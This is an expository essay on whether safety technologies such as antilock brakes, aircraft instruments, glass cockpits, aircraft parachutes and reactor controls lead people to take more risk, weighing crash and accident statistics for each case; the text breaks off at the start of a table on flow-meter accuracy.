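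The studies of instrumented cars and Oslo taxis found opposite results on headway. One likely reason is that the taxi drivers knew their brakes better. A NHTSA telephone survey found that most drivers had heard of antilock brakes, but many didn't know what they did or even whether their own car had them. The pedal pulses only during hard braking, which private drivers might do a few times a year, so they have little chance to notice the device.

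Pedestrian deaths are another reason to doubt that private drivers took many more risks. If drivers with antilock brakes had generally been faster and less attentive, they should have hit more pedestrians. Kahane found 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, on dry roads as well as wet. Evans mentions a separate study of fatal crashes in which antilock brakes raised the risk for people inside the car and lowered it for everyone else. Risk compensation would normally shift harm from the people inside the car to those outside.

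The economists Clifford Winston and Vikram Maheshri and the engineer Fred Mannering found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, according to Purdue News' *Study* (2006). They modeled the chance of an accident for 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. They took the result as a sign that drivers were trading the extra safety for quicker trips. As an example, Mannering said he took care not to tailgate or accelerate hard on slick roads in his 1969 MG, because it lacked the brakes and other devices in his newer car.

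The sample was too small to support that conclusion. The drivers had 614 accidents in five years, or about 0.09 per driver each year. If the 270 people who got antilock brakes switched halfway through on average, they would have had about 63 accidents afterwards. A 10% cut would mean about six fewer, but a count that size typically varies by about eight through chance alone. Only 16 of the 614 accidents caused an injury, which is far too few to judge airbags. The result is consistent with both complete offsetting and the full benefit the German engineers had predicted. The study also did not measure speed, so the quicker trips are inferred from the missing benefit, an inference Evans warned against.

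### Did drivers use the brakes wrongly?

Before antilock brakes, driving instructors taught people to pump the pedal on slippery roads so that the wheels wouldn't lock. With antilock brakes, pumping weakens the braking, and drivers should press the pedal hard and hold it down. People who felt the pedal shake or heard the noise might also think something was broken and lift their foot. In the NHTSA telephone survey, drivers often misread these signals, sometimes in ways that could be dangerous.

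Drivers who pump antilock brakes lose the benefit because they keep a habit that was right for older brakes. In accident figures, this looks like risk compensation, but the cause is almost the opposite, because these drivers haven't changed their behavior. Training would restore the benefit for them, whereas it might make a driver who likes speed go even faster.

The best evidence on knowledge comes from Britain. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of fairly new cars and got usable answers from about 21,000, who reported 1,684 accidents in a year. They estimated the effect of antilock brakes for three groups of drivers, adjusting for age, sex, experience, mileage and type of road. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

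| Drivers | Change in accidents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Men up to 55 | −16% | −28% to −1% |
| Older men | +10% | −11% to +36% |
| Women | +18% | −1% to +40% |
| All | −3% | −12% to +7% |

Most people knew little about antilock brakes. Younger men knew the most and women the least. Among younger men, older men and women alike, drivers of cars with antilock brakes reported fewer accidents the more they knew about them. Younger men who knew nothing about the brakes got no benefit from them. Women who knew the most had about as many accidents as women without antilock brakes, and the best-informed older men still had more accidents than older men without them. Broughton and Baughan therefore attributed only part of the problem to ignorance. They suggested that younger men might press the pedal harder, respond better to the feedback or spot an emergency sooner.

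These numbers are uncertain because only about a quarter of the owners replied, a sixth of those didn't say whether their car had antilock brakes, and the ranges for women and older men include no change. People who learn how their brakes work may also be careful drivers in other ways. Still, the best-informed drivers had fewer accidents, when they should have had more if knowing about antilock brakes mainly tempted people to speed.

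Misuse is a less convincing explanation for cars running off the road. One theory was that frightened drivers brake hard and wrench the steering wheel. With locked wheels the car would slide straight on, but with antilock brakes it would follow the steering and leave the road. NHTSA tested this by staging sudden emergencies on a test track and in a driving simulator. Drivers did brake and steer, sometimes far too sharply, but few left the road because of it, whether the surface was wet or dry. On wet pavement, antilock brakes significantly reduced crashes. Other parts of the programme found no systematic fault in the equipment, and a review of individual crash reports was inconclusive.

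### Who bought the first cars?

People who choose a car with a new safety device may not drive like everybody else, which can bias comparisons in either direction. In the British survey, drivers with antilock brakes reported about 10% fewer accidents before any adjustment, but they were more often middle-aged men with larger cars, and they drove further. Most of the benefit disappeared once Broughton and Baughan allowed for these differences. In Washington State, safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with the devices, which would make any device look better than it is.

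Pfafferott describes a ranking of 70 types of car by their share of accidents in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, adjusted for mileage. Powerful, sporty cars ranked badly despite having some of the best equipment for avoiding crashes, while many weaker cars with poorer equipment did well. He read this as evidence that sporty driving quickly uses up a safety gain. It could equally mean that people who like driving fast buy fast cars, and a ranking of models can't distinguish between these explanations.

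Buyers' choice of brakes can't explain the Munich result, because the researchers decided who got which taxi. It also can't explain much of the American result. Kahane and Evans compared versions of the same car before and after the maker made antilock brakes standard, so most buyers had not chosen them as an extra.

The benefit of antilock brakes grew in later American crash data, whereas it should have shrunk if drivers compensated, as Wilde supposed, once they learned what their brakes could do. NHTSA statisticians found that in crashes from 1995 and 1996, cars with antilock brakes hit fixed objects head-on less often than other cars, though the first cars with the system had done so more often. By 2000, according to Mazzae and colleagues, the system seemed to reduce pedestrian crashes, rollovers and cars running off the road, though side impacts went up. The benefit was smaller for deaths,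 because a rise in fatal rollovers among light trucks and vans cancelled most of it.

Drivers may have learned to use antilock brakes, or the newer versions may have worked better. Either would fit misuse or early technical problems better than a growing taste for risk. The Munich and Oslo studies remain good evidence that professional drivers offset some of the safety gain by taking more risks. The evidence that private drivers did the same is thin, and nobody has firmly explained why the first cars with antilock brakes left the road so often.

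### Where the gains lasted

A locked wheel is more dangerous for motorcyclists than for drivers, because a motorcycle with a locked front wheel usually falls over within a second or so. Many riders therefore brake too gently at first. In German tests, riders stopped in shorter distances with antilock brakes, mostly because they reached full braking sooner. Without the system, the time they took to reach full braking grew disproportionately with speed. Greater confidence makes these riders safer because they use braking power they had previously left unused. *Motorrad Kurven-ABS*, a report from the German federal road research institute (BASt), attributes the European Union's rule on motorcycle antilock brakes, which dates from January 2017, to their positive effect.

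Electronic stability control grew out of the same technology, but it addresses skids caused by entering a bend too fast, which Kahane had warned antilock brakes do nothing to prevent. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is moving. If the two diverge, it brakes individual wheels to pull the car back into line, even if the driver has not touched the brake pedal. Drivers need no technique to use it and have no old habit to unlearn. Most rarely feel it working, so it gives them less reason to drive harder.

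In 2006 Mannering expected drivers to compensate for stability control too. German crash records since then suggest otherwise. Among new cars, most of which had the system, the crashes it is meant to prevent fell sharply, and by more than other crashes. New cars also improved in other ways, so stability control can't be credited with the whole drop, but a large offset from riskier driving would have been hard to miss.

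*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026), which shares two authors with the Washington State study, used far better data to study newer driver-assistance systems, which can warn a driver or brake and steer for her. The data covered every registered car and every accident in Texas over nine years. The paper found that the systems cut a driver's risk of an accident by 11 to 14%. That reduction already includes any added risk from drivers paying less attention or going faster.

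## How did flight instruments open up bad-weather flying, and at what risk?

Good instruments let pilots make flights that would probably kill them otherwise, because people cannot fly in cloud by feel. Drivers with antilock brakes, by comparison, use the same roads as before. From the 1930s onwards, better instruments allowed aircraft to land in steadily worse weather, within limits set by regulators. Airlines became far safer over the following decades. Private pilots eventually got much of the same technology, with more freedom to choose when to use it, and their safety record is mixed.

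### Why pilots lose their balance in cloud

The inner ear detects turning with three loops of fluid. When the head starts to rotate, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hairs, which the brain interprets as a turn. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up after ten or twenty seconds and the feeling fades. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving for a while, and the person feels a turn in the opposite direction. If a turn begins slowly enough, the person feels nothing. On the ground, people's eyes correct these errors, but a pilot inside a cloud can't see the ground or the horizon.

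His sense of weight doesn't help either. In a well-flown turn, the force he feels presses him straight down into his seat however steeply the aircraft is banked, so he thinks he is upright. If a wing drops one degree a second, too slowly for most people to notice, the aircraft is banked 30 degrees after half a minute. The lift now points partly sideways and holds up only 87% of the weight (cos 30° = 0.87), so the aircraft descends and speeds up. If the pilot pulls the nose up without first levelling the wings, he tightens the turn and may lose height even faster. In a University of Illinois experiment in 1954, twenty pilots with no instrument training flew into simulated cloud. All of them lost control, after an average of 178 seconds.

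Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind* (1989) describes early pilots who believed they could get through any weather "by the seat of their pants", and many of them died trying. The weather was also a commercial problem, because an airline that had to cancel flights whenever it was bad could not compete with trains.

### Doolittle's flight

In the 1920s the industrialist Daniel Guggenheim paid for a laboratory at Mitchel Field, on Long Island, to work on flying in fog. The Army lent it Lieutenant James Doolittle, a long-distance pilot with a doctorate in aeronautics. Engineers in England and France had already tried, unsuccessfully, to guide pilots with tethered balloons lined up with the runway, an electrified cable, and weights dragged beneath the aircraft. Doolittle's group combined new cockpit instruments with radio. On 24 September 1929 he flew using five aids, each replacing something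 he would normally have seen.

The artificial horizon stands in for the real one when the pilot can't see it. It contains a gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel that keeps pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around it. A bar linked to the gyroscope stays level with the horizon outside, so the pilot can see at a glance whether the wings are level and whether the nose is up or down. The directional gyro uses the same principle to show the aircraft's heading. Pilots already had magnetic compasses, but a compass needle swings about in a turn. The gyro stays steady, though it drifts slowly and the pilot has to reset it from time to time.

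Doolittle read his height from a sensitive altimeter. An altimeter measures air pressure, which falls as an aircraft climbs, but near the ground a change of ten feet (3 metres) alters the pressure by less than 0.04%. Ordinary altimeters of the time were too crude for a landing. Pressure also changes with the weather, so a pilot needs the current pressure on the ground before he can trust the altimeter.

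The last two aids were radio signals. A radio range sent a beam along the line of the runway, and a pair of vibrating reeds in the cockpit showed Doolittle his position relative to the beam. If he drifted to the right, the left reed vibrated more strongly, and when he was on course both vibrated equally. A separate reed vibrated as he approached a marker beacon on the ground, stopped when he was above it and started again as he flew away, which told him how far he was from the runway.

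Thick fog covered the field that morning. Doolittle took off alone, climbed out of the fog at about 500 feet and landed ten minutes later. When Guggenheim arrived, he insisted that a second pilot, Ben Kelsey, go along on the official flight. According to *Flying Blind*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Doolittle flew for fifteen minutes under a hood that blocked his view outside the cockpit. Kelsey held his hands in the air so that nobody could claim he was flying.

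Doolittle glided straight into the ground at 60 mph (97 km/h) with some power on, and the strong undercarriage of his training plane absorbed the shock. This spared him the hardest part of a normal landing, judging the last few feet and raising the nose at the right moment. He had made more than a hundred practice flights under the hood but still called this approach and landing "sloppy". The flight showed that instruments could give a pilot enough information to land, but it provided little evidence of how safely an ordinary crew could do the same in a heavier airliner that came in much faster.

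### From blind landings to weather minimums

Engineers spent the next two decades trying to turn Doolittle's demonstration into routine practice. *Blind Landings* (Conway, 2006), a history of the American effort, describes how systems meant for landing blind gradually became systems for guiding an approach. Pilots were willing to follow instruments most of the way down but did not want to rely on them for the landing itself.

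The instrument landing system, or ILS, reflects that compromise. According to a timeline in Plane & Pilot, six airports had it in 1941, and it is still in use. One transmitter sends out two overlapping beams, one on each side of the runway's centreline. A second transmitter sends out two more, one above and one below a path that slopes up from the runway at about 3 degrees. A cockpit instrument compares the strength of the two signals in each pair and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is left or right of the path, and above or below it. Doolittle's two reeds had already shown pilots whether they were left or right, and the addition of vertical guidance gave them a precise path down to the runway.

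The pilot follows this path down to a published decision height. If he can't see the runway or its lights by then, he has to climb away and either try again or go to another airport. There is also a limit on runway visual range, which is how far a pilot on the runway can see along it. Together these limits are called the weather minimum. An airline with better instruments can't land in worse weather until the regulator lowers the minimum.

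The aiREFORM website describes how the FAA lowered the first of these caps. Under what became Category I, crews could descend to 200 feet (61 metres) before they had to see something outside the cockpit, and needed a visual range of at least 1,800 feet, or 2,600 feet for four-engined jets. The FAA then created Category II for airlines with better equipment and training. Airlines that qualified could at first descend only to 150 feet, but after six months of successful operation the FAA could allow them to go down to 100 feet.

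The table shows what these limits mean for a crew flying at 140 knots (259 km/h) on a 3-degree path. Each second, the aircraft covers 236 feet and descends about 12 feet. The last column is the visual range divided by the aircraft's speed.

| Category | Decision height | Minimum visual range | Time from decision height to the ground | Runway in sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft | 1,800 ft | 16 seconds | 8 seconds ahead |
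| II, first six months | 150 ft | 1,600 ft | 12 seconds | 7 seconds ahead |
| II | 100 ft | 1,200 ft | 8 seconds | 5 seconds ahead |
| IIIa | below 100 ft, or none | 700 ft | at most 8 seconds | 3 seconds ahead |
| IIIb | below 50 ft, or none | 150 ft | at most 4 seconds | 0.6 seconds ahead |

In Category I the crew has about 15 seconds to check that the aircraft is lined up and land it by eye, and in Category II about half that. At the lower end of Category III the pilots see almost nothing before the wheels touch, so they can do little to correct a bad approach by eye. According to AOPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the aircraft therefore needs either automatic landing equipment or a head-up display, which projects guidance into the pilot's view of the runway. A further category, IIIc, would have no limits, but no aircraft had approval for it when AOPA wrote.

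An automatic landing system follows the ILS beams down and uses a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground, to decide when to raise the nose. A crew that can't see the runway has no good way to rescue a landing if the system fails just above the ground, so engineers had to make failure extremely unlikely. British regulators, who approved some of the first automatic landings, set a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. One solution was to fit three control channels and let any two outvote the third. If each channel fails once in 10,000 landings, the chance that at least two fail on the same landing is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or one in 33 million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it doesn't account for a fault in a part or a piece of software that all three channels share.

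The FAA also required displays that ordinary pilots could use. Doolittle had been exceptionally skilled and had rehearsed a hundred times. *AC 120-28A* (1971) allowed Category III landings with a visual range as low as 700 feet at designated airports, but the displays for a manual takeover had to be good enough for "a pilot of average skill" to land consistently. A later circular, *AC 120-28B*, relaxed some of the requirements because experience had shown they were "too stringent". The limits still depend on equipment. Under the FAA's *Procedures for the Evaluation and Approval of Facilities* (2018), the agency can authorise different minimums for different operators according to what their aircraft carry.

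The airlines used the better instruments to land in worse weather, but they did so in steps, and the FAA required evidence that each step had gone well before allowing the next. Crews could not decide to descend lower just because they trusted their new equipment.

### What happened to airline safety

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that airline passengers worldwide had about a one in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane in 1968–77. The risk fell to one in 1.3 million in 1988–97, one in 7.9 million in 2008–17 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, about a fortieth of the 1968–77 level.

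Total deaths fell as well, although far more people fly. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2018, which at Barnett's rates implies roughly 900 deaths a year at the start of that period and 300 at the end. This record is hard to reconcile with Perrow's complaint about technological fixes. Airlines did gain performance, flying more people in worse weather, but their passengers are also much safer than they used to be.

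Instruments deserve only part of the credit. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines, and airlines added radar, ground-proximity and collision warnings, simulators and better crew training. Barnett's figures also begin in 1968, when instrument approaches had been routine for years, so they don't cover the period when the first blind-flying instruments should have made the most difference. They do show that flying became safer despite the long relaxation of weather minimums. That improvement would have been much harder to achieve if low-visibility landings had been nearly as dangerous as early attempts to fly through fog.

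### Digital cockpits in light aircraft

Private pilots had a similar chance in the early 2000s, when makers of light aircraft replaced round dials with computer screens, an arrangement pilots call a glass cockpit. One screen combines the artificial horizon, speed, height and heading, and another can show a moving map, the weather and the terrain. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined aircraft had digital displays.

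The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, expected the screens to improve safety. To test this, its *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) compared digital and conventional versions of the same makes and models, built between 2002 and 2006. AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reported on the study in *No Measurable Improvement* (2010). The accident counts below come from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, and the rates from Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*.

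| | Digital | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the study | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–08 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–08 | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–07 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–07 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

(Trescott gives the two total rates the other way round, but the NTSB's own summary says that the conventional aircraft had the slightly higher one.)

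The aircraft with digital displays had accidents about as often as the others, but fatal accidents 2.4 times as often. The fatal accident rates are uncertain because they cover only two years, and AeroSafety World repeats the NTSB's warning that they are based on small numbers. The difference in the share of accidents that were fatal is more reliable because it uses all 266 accidents. That difference is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

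Pilot inexperience doesn't explain it either. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA about the study, notes that the accident pilots in digital aircraft had more flying hours, higher qualifications and more experience with their type of aircraft than those in conventional aircraft. But the aircraft were used differently. Conventional aircraft flew more hours a year, often for lessons and on short flights, while digital aircraft made longer trips and spent more time on instrument flight plans. The average trip on accident flights was 96 miles for digital aircraft and 25 for conventional ones.

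This matters because students have many minor accidents. They bounce on landing or run off the runway at low speed, usually in good weather and often with an instructor beside them. A pilot who crashes in cloud on a long trip will probably hit the ground much faster. The two groups can therefore have similar numbers of accidents but very different numbers of deaths.

### Was it the aircraft or the mission?

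At the board's public meeting, board member Robert Sumwalt asked whether the differences came from "the aircraft or the mission", and a staff member replied that he couldn't say for sure. AOPA's *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions* objected that the fatal rates did not account for mission type. Trescott, a flight instructor who specialises in digital cockpits, tried to estimate how much mission could matter. From 2007 figures for all American private flying, he calculated fatal accident rates of about 0.46 per 100,000 hours for lessons and 1.70 for personal and business trips. The second rate is 3.7 times the first, more than enough to produce the NTSB's gap if one group flew mostly lessons and the other mostly trips.

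Trescott concluded that aircraft with digital screens were safer than the general fleet on similar trips. But the general fleet includes aircraft more than 80 years old, so his comparison doesn't show whether new aircraft with screens are safer than new aircraft with dials.

The NTSB's breakdowns suggest that the purpose of the flight doesn't fully explain the digital group's higher fatal accident rate. Both groups had equally low rates on lessons, but the digital group's was higher on personal and business trips. It was also higher by day and by night, and in clear weather and in cloud. But these categories are broad. A personal trip in clear weather could be a fifteen-mile flight for lunch or a mountain crossing in a faster aircraft.

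A reader who replied to Trescott's article wrote that a glass cockpit "invites" a pilot to attempt trips in bad conditions that he might otherwise have cancelled. If so, the screens are partly responsible for the longer trips and extra hours in cloud, and a researcher who adjusts for those differences removes the behavior that risk compensation predicts. The NTSB had no data on why pilots chose their trips. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same pilots before and after they got digital displays, and record the flights they cancelled as well as the ones they made.

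Two years later, AOPA's safety institute studied the same question with more data. *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft* (2012), by its statistician David Jack Kenny, covered more than 20,000 aircraft and their accidents in the United States between 2001 and 2010. Kenny argued that the NTSB had missed a change in the fleet. Screens arrived at almost the same time as fast new designs from Cirrus and Columbia, and nearly all of those aircraft had screens. Nobody knew how many hours each model flew, so he counted aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year). The rates below are calculated from his counts.

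| Type of aircraft | Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years, conventional | Digital | Share of conventional aircraft-years | Share of digital aircraft-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small older designs, often used for training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% | 14% |
| More powerful older designs | 1.2 | 0.7 | 57% | 34% |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4% | 51% |
| All | 1.1 | 1.3 | 100% | 100% |

Within each type, the digital aircraft had a lower fatal accident rate than the conventional ones. The digital fleet's overall rate was still higher, because half its service was in the new designs, which had the most fatal accidents with either kind of panel. With the same mix of types as the conventional fleet, the digital fleet would have had a rate of about 0.7, roughly a third lower than the conventional rate.

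That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the rates for conventional panels, the older designs with screens would have had about 25 fatal accidents, and they had 16. Chance can produce a gap that big, and Kenny treated it as a hint. He was more confident that an aircraft's model and use mattered far more than its panel. One weakness of his measure is that it counts an aircraft that sits in a hangar as much as one that flies every day. AOPA later withdrew the report from its website, and the notice on its page *Report compares glass, analog panel safety* doesn't explain why.

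Kenny also found that in the larger Cessnas, the rate of fatal accidents from flying into terrain, straying into cloud or poor instrument flying was almost 40% lower with screens, though this rests on four accidents in the digital aircraft. Better instruments ought to prevent such accidents. But accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings, most of them not fatal, were more common with screens in every type of aircraft he looked at, and over 60% more common in the larger Cessnas. Kenny suspected that pilots found moving strips of numbers harder to read quickly than a needle on a dial, or spent too long looking at the display instead of out of the window, neither of which would be risk compensation.

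Better instruments also benefited a small part of private flying. By the FAA's estimates, comparable aircraft spent about 9% of their time in cloud or very poor visibility and another 8% in clear weather at night. Kenny had no data on whether pilots with screens flew more often in these conditions. If they did, he wrote, they had gained "increased utility at an equivalent level of safety", meaning the instruments had let them fly on more days and at worse times but had not reduced accidents.

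### The parachute

Cirrus aircraft also have a safety device that airliners lack, a parachute big enough to lower the whole aircraft to the ground. The pilot pulls a handle in the ceiling, and a rocket drags the parachute out. The company won approval for its first model, the SR20, in 1998, and the faster SR22 followed in 2000.

For the first decade the results were disappointing. Between 2001 and 2010, Cirrus aircraft had about twice as many fatal accidents per aircraft-year as comparable Cessnas, which had no parachute. The causes of the accidents suggest an explanation other than overconfidence. A third of the fatal accidents in Cirrus and Columbia aircraft with digital displays began with a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly or pulling up too hard. In comparable older designs the share was about a ninth. More than half of the fatal accidents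 happened in daylight and clear weather, so neither the weather nor misplaced faith in screens can account for most of them. Kenny found no significant difference in pilots' qualifications or total experience. He thought the fast new designs might need time and better training, as some earlier models had.

The parachute could not help in many of the stalls because they began too low. According to the manufacturer's handbook, the aircraft loses about 400 feet before the parachute steadies it if the pilot pulls the handle in level flight, and 920 feet if the pilot pulls it after one turn of a spin. Pilots commonly circle an airfield at about 1,000 feet and are well below that when they make the last turn towards the runway, so a spin there leaves no time for the parachute to work. In other accidents the pilot had enough height but pulled the handle too late. Kenny credited the parachute with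 saving dozens of lives, but only when pilots recognised the danger early enough to use it.

Cirrus had already revised its factory course after a run of early accidents in the SR22. In the early 2010s, the company and its owners' association changed the training again and began to teach pilots to treat the parachute as a first choice in an emergency. Before take-off, pilots were to say aloud the height above which they would pull the handle, so that they would not have to weigh the loss of the aircraft while it was falling. Over the next few years, the owners' association counted more parachute landings, while fatal accidents fell from over ten a year around 2011 to a handful in 2014, although the fleet was growing.

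Training may not deserve all the credit, because newer Cirrus aircraft had also gained software that nudges the controls away from a stall, and the association has an interest in promoting the parachute. But Wilde's theory predicts that pilots who learned to trust the parachute would fly more dangerously until the deaths returned, and the opposite seems to have happened. Like the drivers who pumped their antilock brakes, the early Cirrus pilots who didn't pull the parachute handle had a device that worked and habits that stopped them from using it.

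### Airlines and private pilots

In the early 2010s the NTSB put the accident rate for American general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying and flight training, at about 6.8 per 100,000 hours, some 40 times the rate for large airliners. More than 400 people were dying in general aviation accidents each year. The fatal accident rate for personal flying had risen 25% over the previous ten years. Digital displays became standard in new light aircraft during that decade, but new aircraft were too small a part of the fleet to have caused the whole rise.

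The two groups differ in more than their instruments. An airliner has two pilots and stronger, more redundant equipment. A dispatcher helps the crew decide whether the flight should go, and US rules forbid the crew to begin the final approach if the reported visibility is below the minimum. Private pilots may begin the approach anyway, but may land only if they can see well enough. They may also take off in fog too thick for them to return and land. They can apply for approval to make Category II landings, but Flying lists a procedures manual, a maintenance programme, a test of the pilot's skill and an in-flight check of the equipment among the requirements.

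Pilots of large airliners need a qualification for each type they fly, but light-aircraft pilots had to take a course on a particular system only if an insurer demanded it. The NTSB found that general training was no longer enough for light aircraft, because their screens had become nearly as complicated as an airliner's and worked differently from one maker to the next. The FAA's written tests didn't include questions on digital displays. The board made six recommendations, most of them about training and information for pilots.

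An accident near Luna, New Mexico, in April 2007 shows why it was worried. The tube that measures airspeed became blocked. With conventional dials the pilot would have lost only his airspeed reading, but on the digital display he lost his height and rate-of-climb readings as well. The display showed only that the air data computer had failed, not why it had failed or whether he could fix the problem in flight.

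## How do control and measurement systems let reactors run at higher power?

A large reactor could produce far more heat than its cooling water can carry away, so its operators must know how much the water can handle and keep the chain reaction within that limit. Control rods and emergency shutdown systems made large reactors possible, much as gyroscopes made it possible to fly in cloud. Better heat measurement has had a smaller effect, letting American plants raise their power by one or two per cent. As with weather minimums in aviation, operators can't make this increase on their own, because each reactor's licence caps its power. The cap matters more than weather minimums do, since a bad reactor accident would mostly harm people who live nearby.

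### Why operators have time to react

When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes one more on average, the power stays level. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. At a reactivity of 0.1%, each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the one before.

In a typical water-cooled reactor, a neutron lasts about 0.0001 seconds before it splits another atom or is lost. If all neutrons appeared at the instant an atom split, a reactivity of 0.1% would multiply the power by e (about 2.7) every 0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 seconds. After one second the power would be about 22,000 times as high, and nobody could move a control rod fast enough to prevent it.

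Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive late. These delayed neutrons come from fragments of split atoms, which release them about 12 seconds later on average. At a reactivity of 0.1%, the other neutrons, called prompt neutrons, can't keep the reaction going by themselves, because each generation would be about 0.55% smaller than the last. The power can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons make up the difference. The fragments release them at a rate of about 0.08 per second, so the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e is roughly

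(0.0065 − 0.001) ÷ (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 70 seconds

The power jumps by about 18% at the start, then grows slowly. After ten seconds it has risen by only a little over a third in total, which leaves time to push in the control rods.

The delay helps only while the reactivity stays below 0.65%. At 0.75%, prompt neutrons alone make each generation 0.1% larger than the last, and the power again grows by a factor of e every 0.1 seconds. Most reactors have some natural protection against this growth. Fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which weakens the reaction. In most designs, the water slows neutrons, which helps them split atoms, so the reaction also weakens if the water boils away.

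### Control rods and emergency shutdown

Control rods contain materials that absorb neutrons, such as boron or cadmium. Operators push the rods further into the core to lower the power and pull them out to raise it. In an emergency shutdown, all the rods go in. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. The shutdown system cuts the current, and the rods fall in within two or three seconds. A power failure also drops them, just as a burst hose applied Westinghouse's automatic brake.

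The sensors that trigger a shutdown can fail, so plants measure important quantities through several separate channels, and commonly any two of four can stop the reactor. At Catawba, in South Carolina, operators had already set one channel to its shutdown position in August 2003 because of a problem with a temperature reading. When a pressure sensor in a second channel failed, the reactor shut down automatically with every rod fully inserted, according to the *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The plant lost some output because of the faulty instruments, but it did not keep running without protection.

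A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At the moment of shutdown, radioactive fragments in the fuel still produce about 7% of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. The more power the reactor was producing before the break, the more heat the pumps have to remove.

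### How Chernobyl's shutdown system added power

At Chernobyl, in Ukraine, the shutdown system could briefly raise the reactor's power before lowering it. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Because the graphite does the slowing, the water mainly absorbs neutrons, so when it boiled, the reactivity rose, which boiled more water. At low power, this effect was stronger than the steadying effect of hot fuel.

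Most of the control rods had a graphite section about 4.5 metres long below the neutron absorber. When the absorber was out of the core, the graphite kept water out of the rod's channel, so that moving the rod changed the reactivity more. The core was 7 metres high, so when an operator fully withdrew a rod, the graphite sat in the middle with about 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started back in, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose until the absorber had travelled far enough to outweigh this effect. The rods took about 18 seconds to go in fully.

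The effect was harmless when enough rods were already partly inserted. But on 26 April 1986, the operators were testing whether a turbine could power the pumps while it slowed down. The reactor's power had dropped well below the planned level, and to raise it they had withdrawn all but the equivalent of about eight rods, although the rules required at least 15. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods started down together. Within seconds the power surged to many times its normal maximum and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died within hours, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Fallout spread across much of Europe, exposing people who had no say in how the reactor was run.

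Specialists still disagree about how much of the Chernobyl power surge came from the control rods and how much from water boiling in the core. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers mostly blamed the operators. By 1992 they put more weight on the reactor's design and thought the emergency shutdown may well have been decisive.

Soviet engineers already knew about the effect from a 1983 test at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The designers told other plants but did not change the rods in time. Chernobyl's emergency button, like the non-automatic train brakes that Charles Francis Adams distrusted, would have worked in most conditions, but not in the conditions that night.

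### How better measurement became more power

Operators can't read a reactor's heat output directly, so they calculate it by multiplying the flow of feedwater, the water that becomes steam, by the energy each kilogram gains. An error of 1% in the flow therefore causes an error of about 1% in the power. The usual flow meter is a venturi, a narrow section of pipe in which the water speeds up and its pressure drops. Faster flow causes a larger drop.

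From 1974, American rules for analysing a loss of cooling water required most plants to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. A plant licensed for 3,000 MW of heat had to show that its emergency cooling would work at 3,060 MW. The extra 2% allowed for the reactor making more heat than its instruments showed.

In the 1990s, makers of ultrasonic flow meters offered a more accurate measurement. The meter made by the American company Caldon sends sound pulses through the water with and against the flow, and those travelling with it arrive slightly sooner. The difference is about 3.5 millionths of a second over half a metre in water moving at 5 metres per second. To measure the flow to within 0.5%, the meter must time that difference to within about 20 billionths of a second.

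Comanche Peak, in Texas, got an exemption from the 2% rule because of its Caldon meter, and in September 1999 the NRC let one of the plant's reactors raise its power by 1%. Other companies wanted the same. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, asked the NRC's commissioners to let any plant use a figure below 2% if it could justify one, and the change took effect that summer.

Suppose the 3,000 MW plant installs a new meter and shows that it can measure its power to within 0.4%. The plant may then apply for a licence of about 3,048 MW (3,060 ÷ 1.004). It gains 48 MW of heat, which makes about 16 MW of electricity, enough for roughly 12,000 American homes. The emergency cooling analysis can stay the same because it already covers 3,060 MW.

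### Does the plant become less safe?

Caldon argued that the reactor becomes safer. *Supplement to Topical Report ER-80P* (Estrada, 2001) compared three kinds of instrument by the chance that a reactor using each one is actually running above 102% of its old licensed power. The last column of the table follows from the same assumptions about errors.

| Instrument | Intended power | Measurement error (two standard deviations) | Chance of exceeding 102% | Chance of exceeding 102.3% |
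|---|---|---|---|---|
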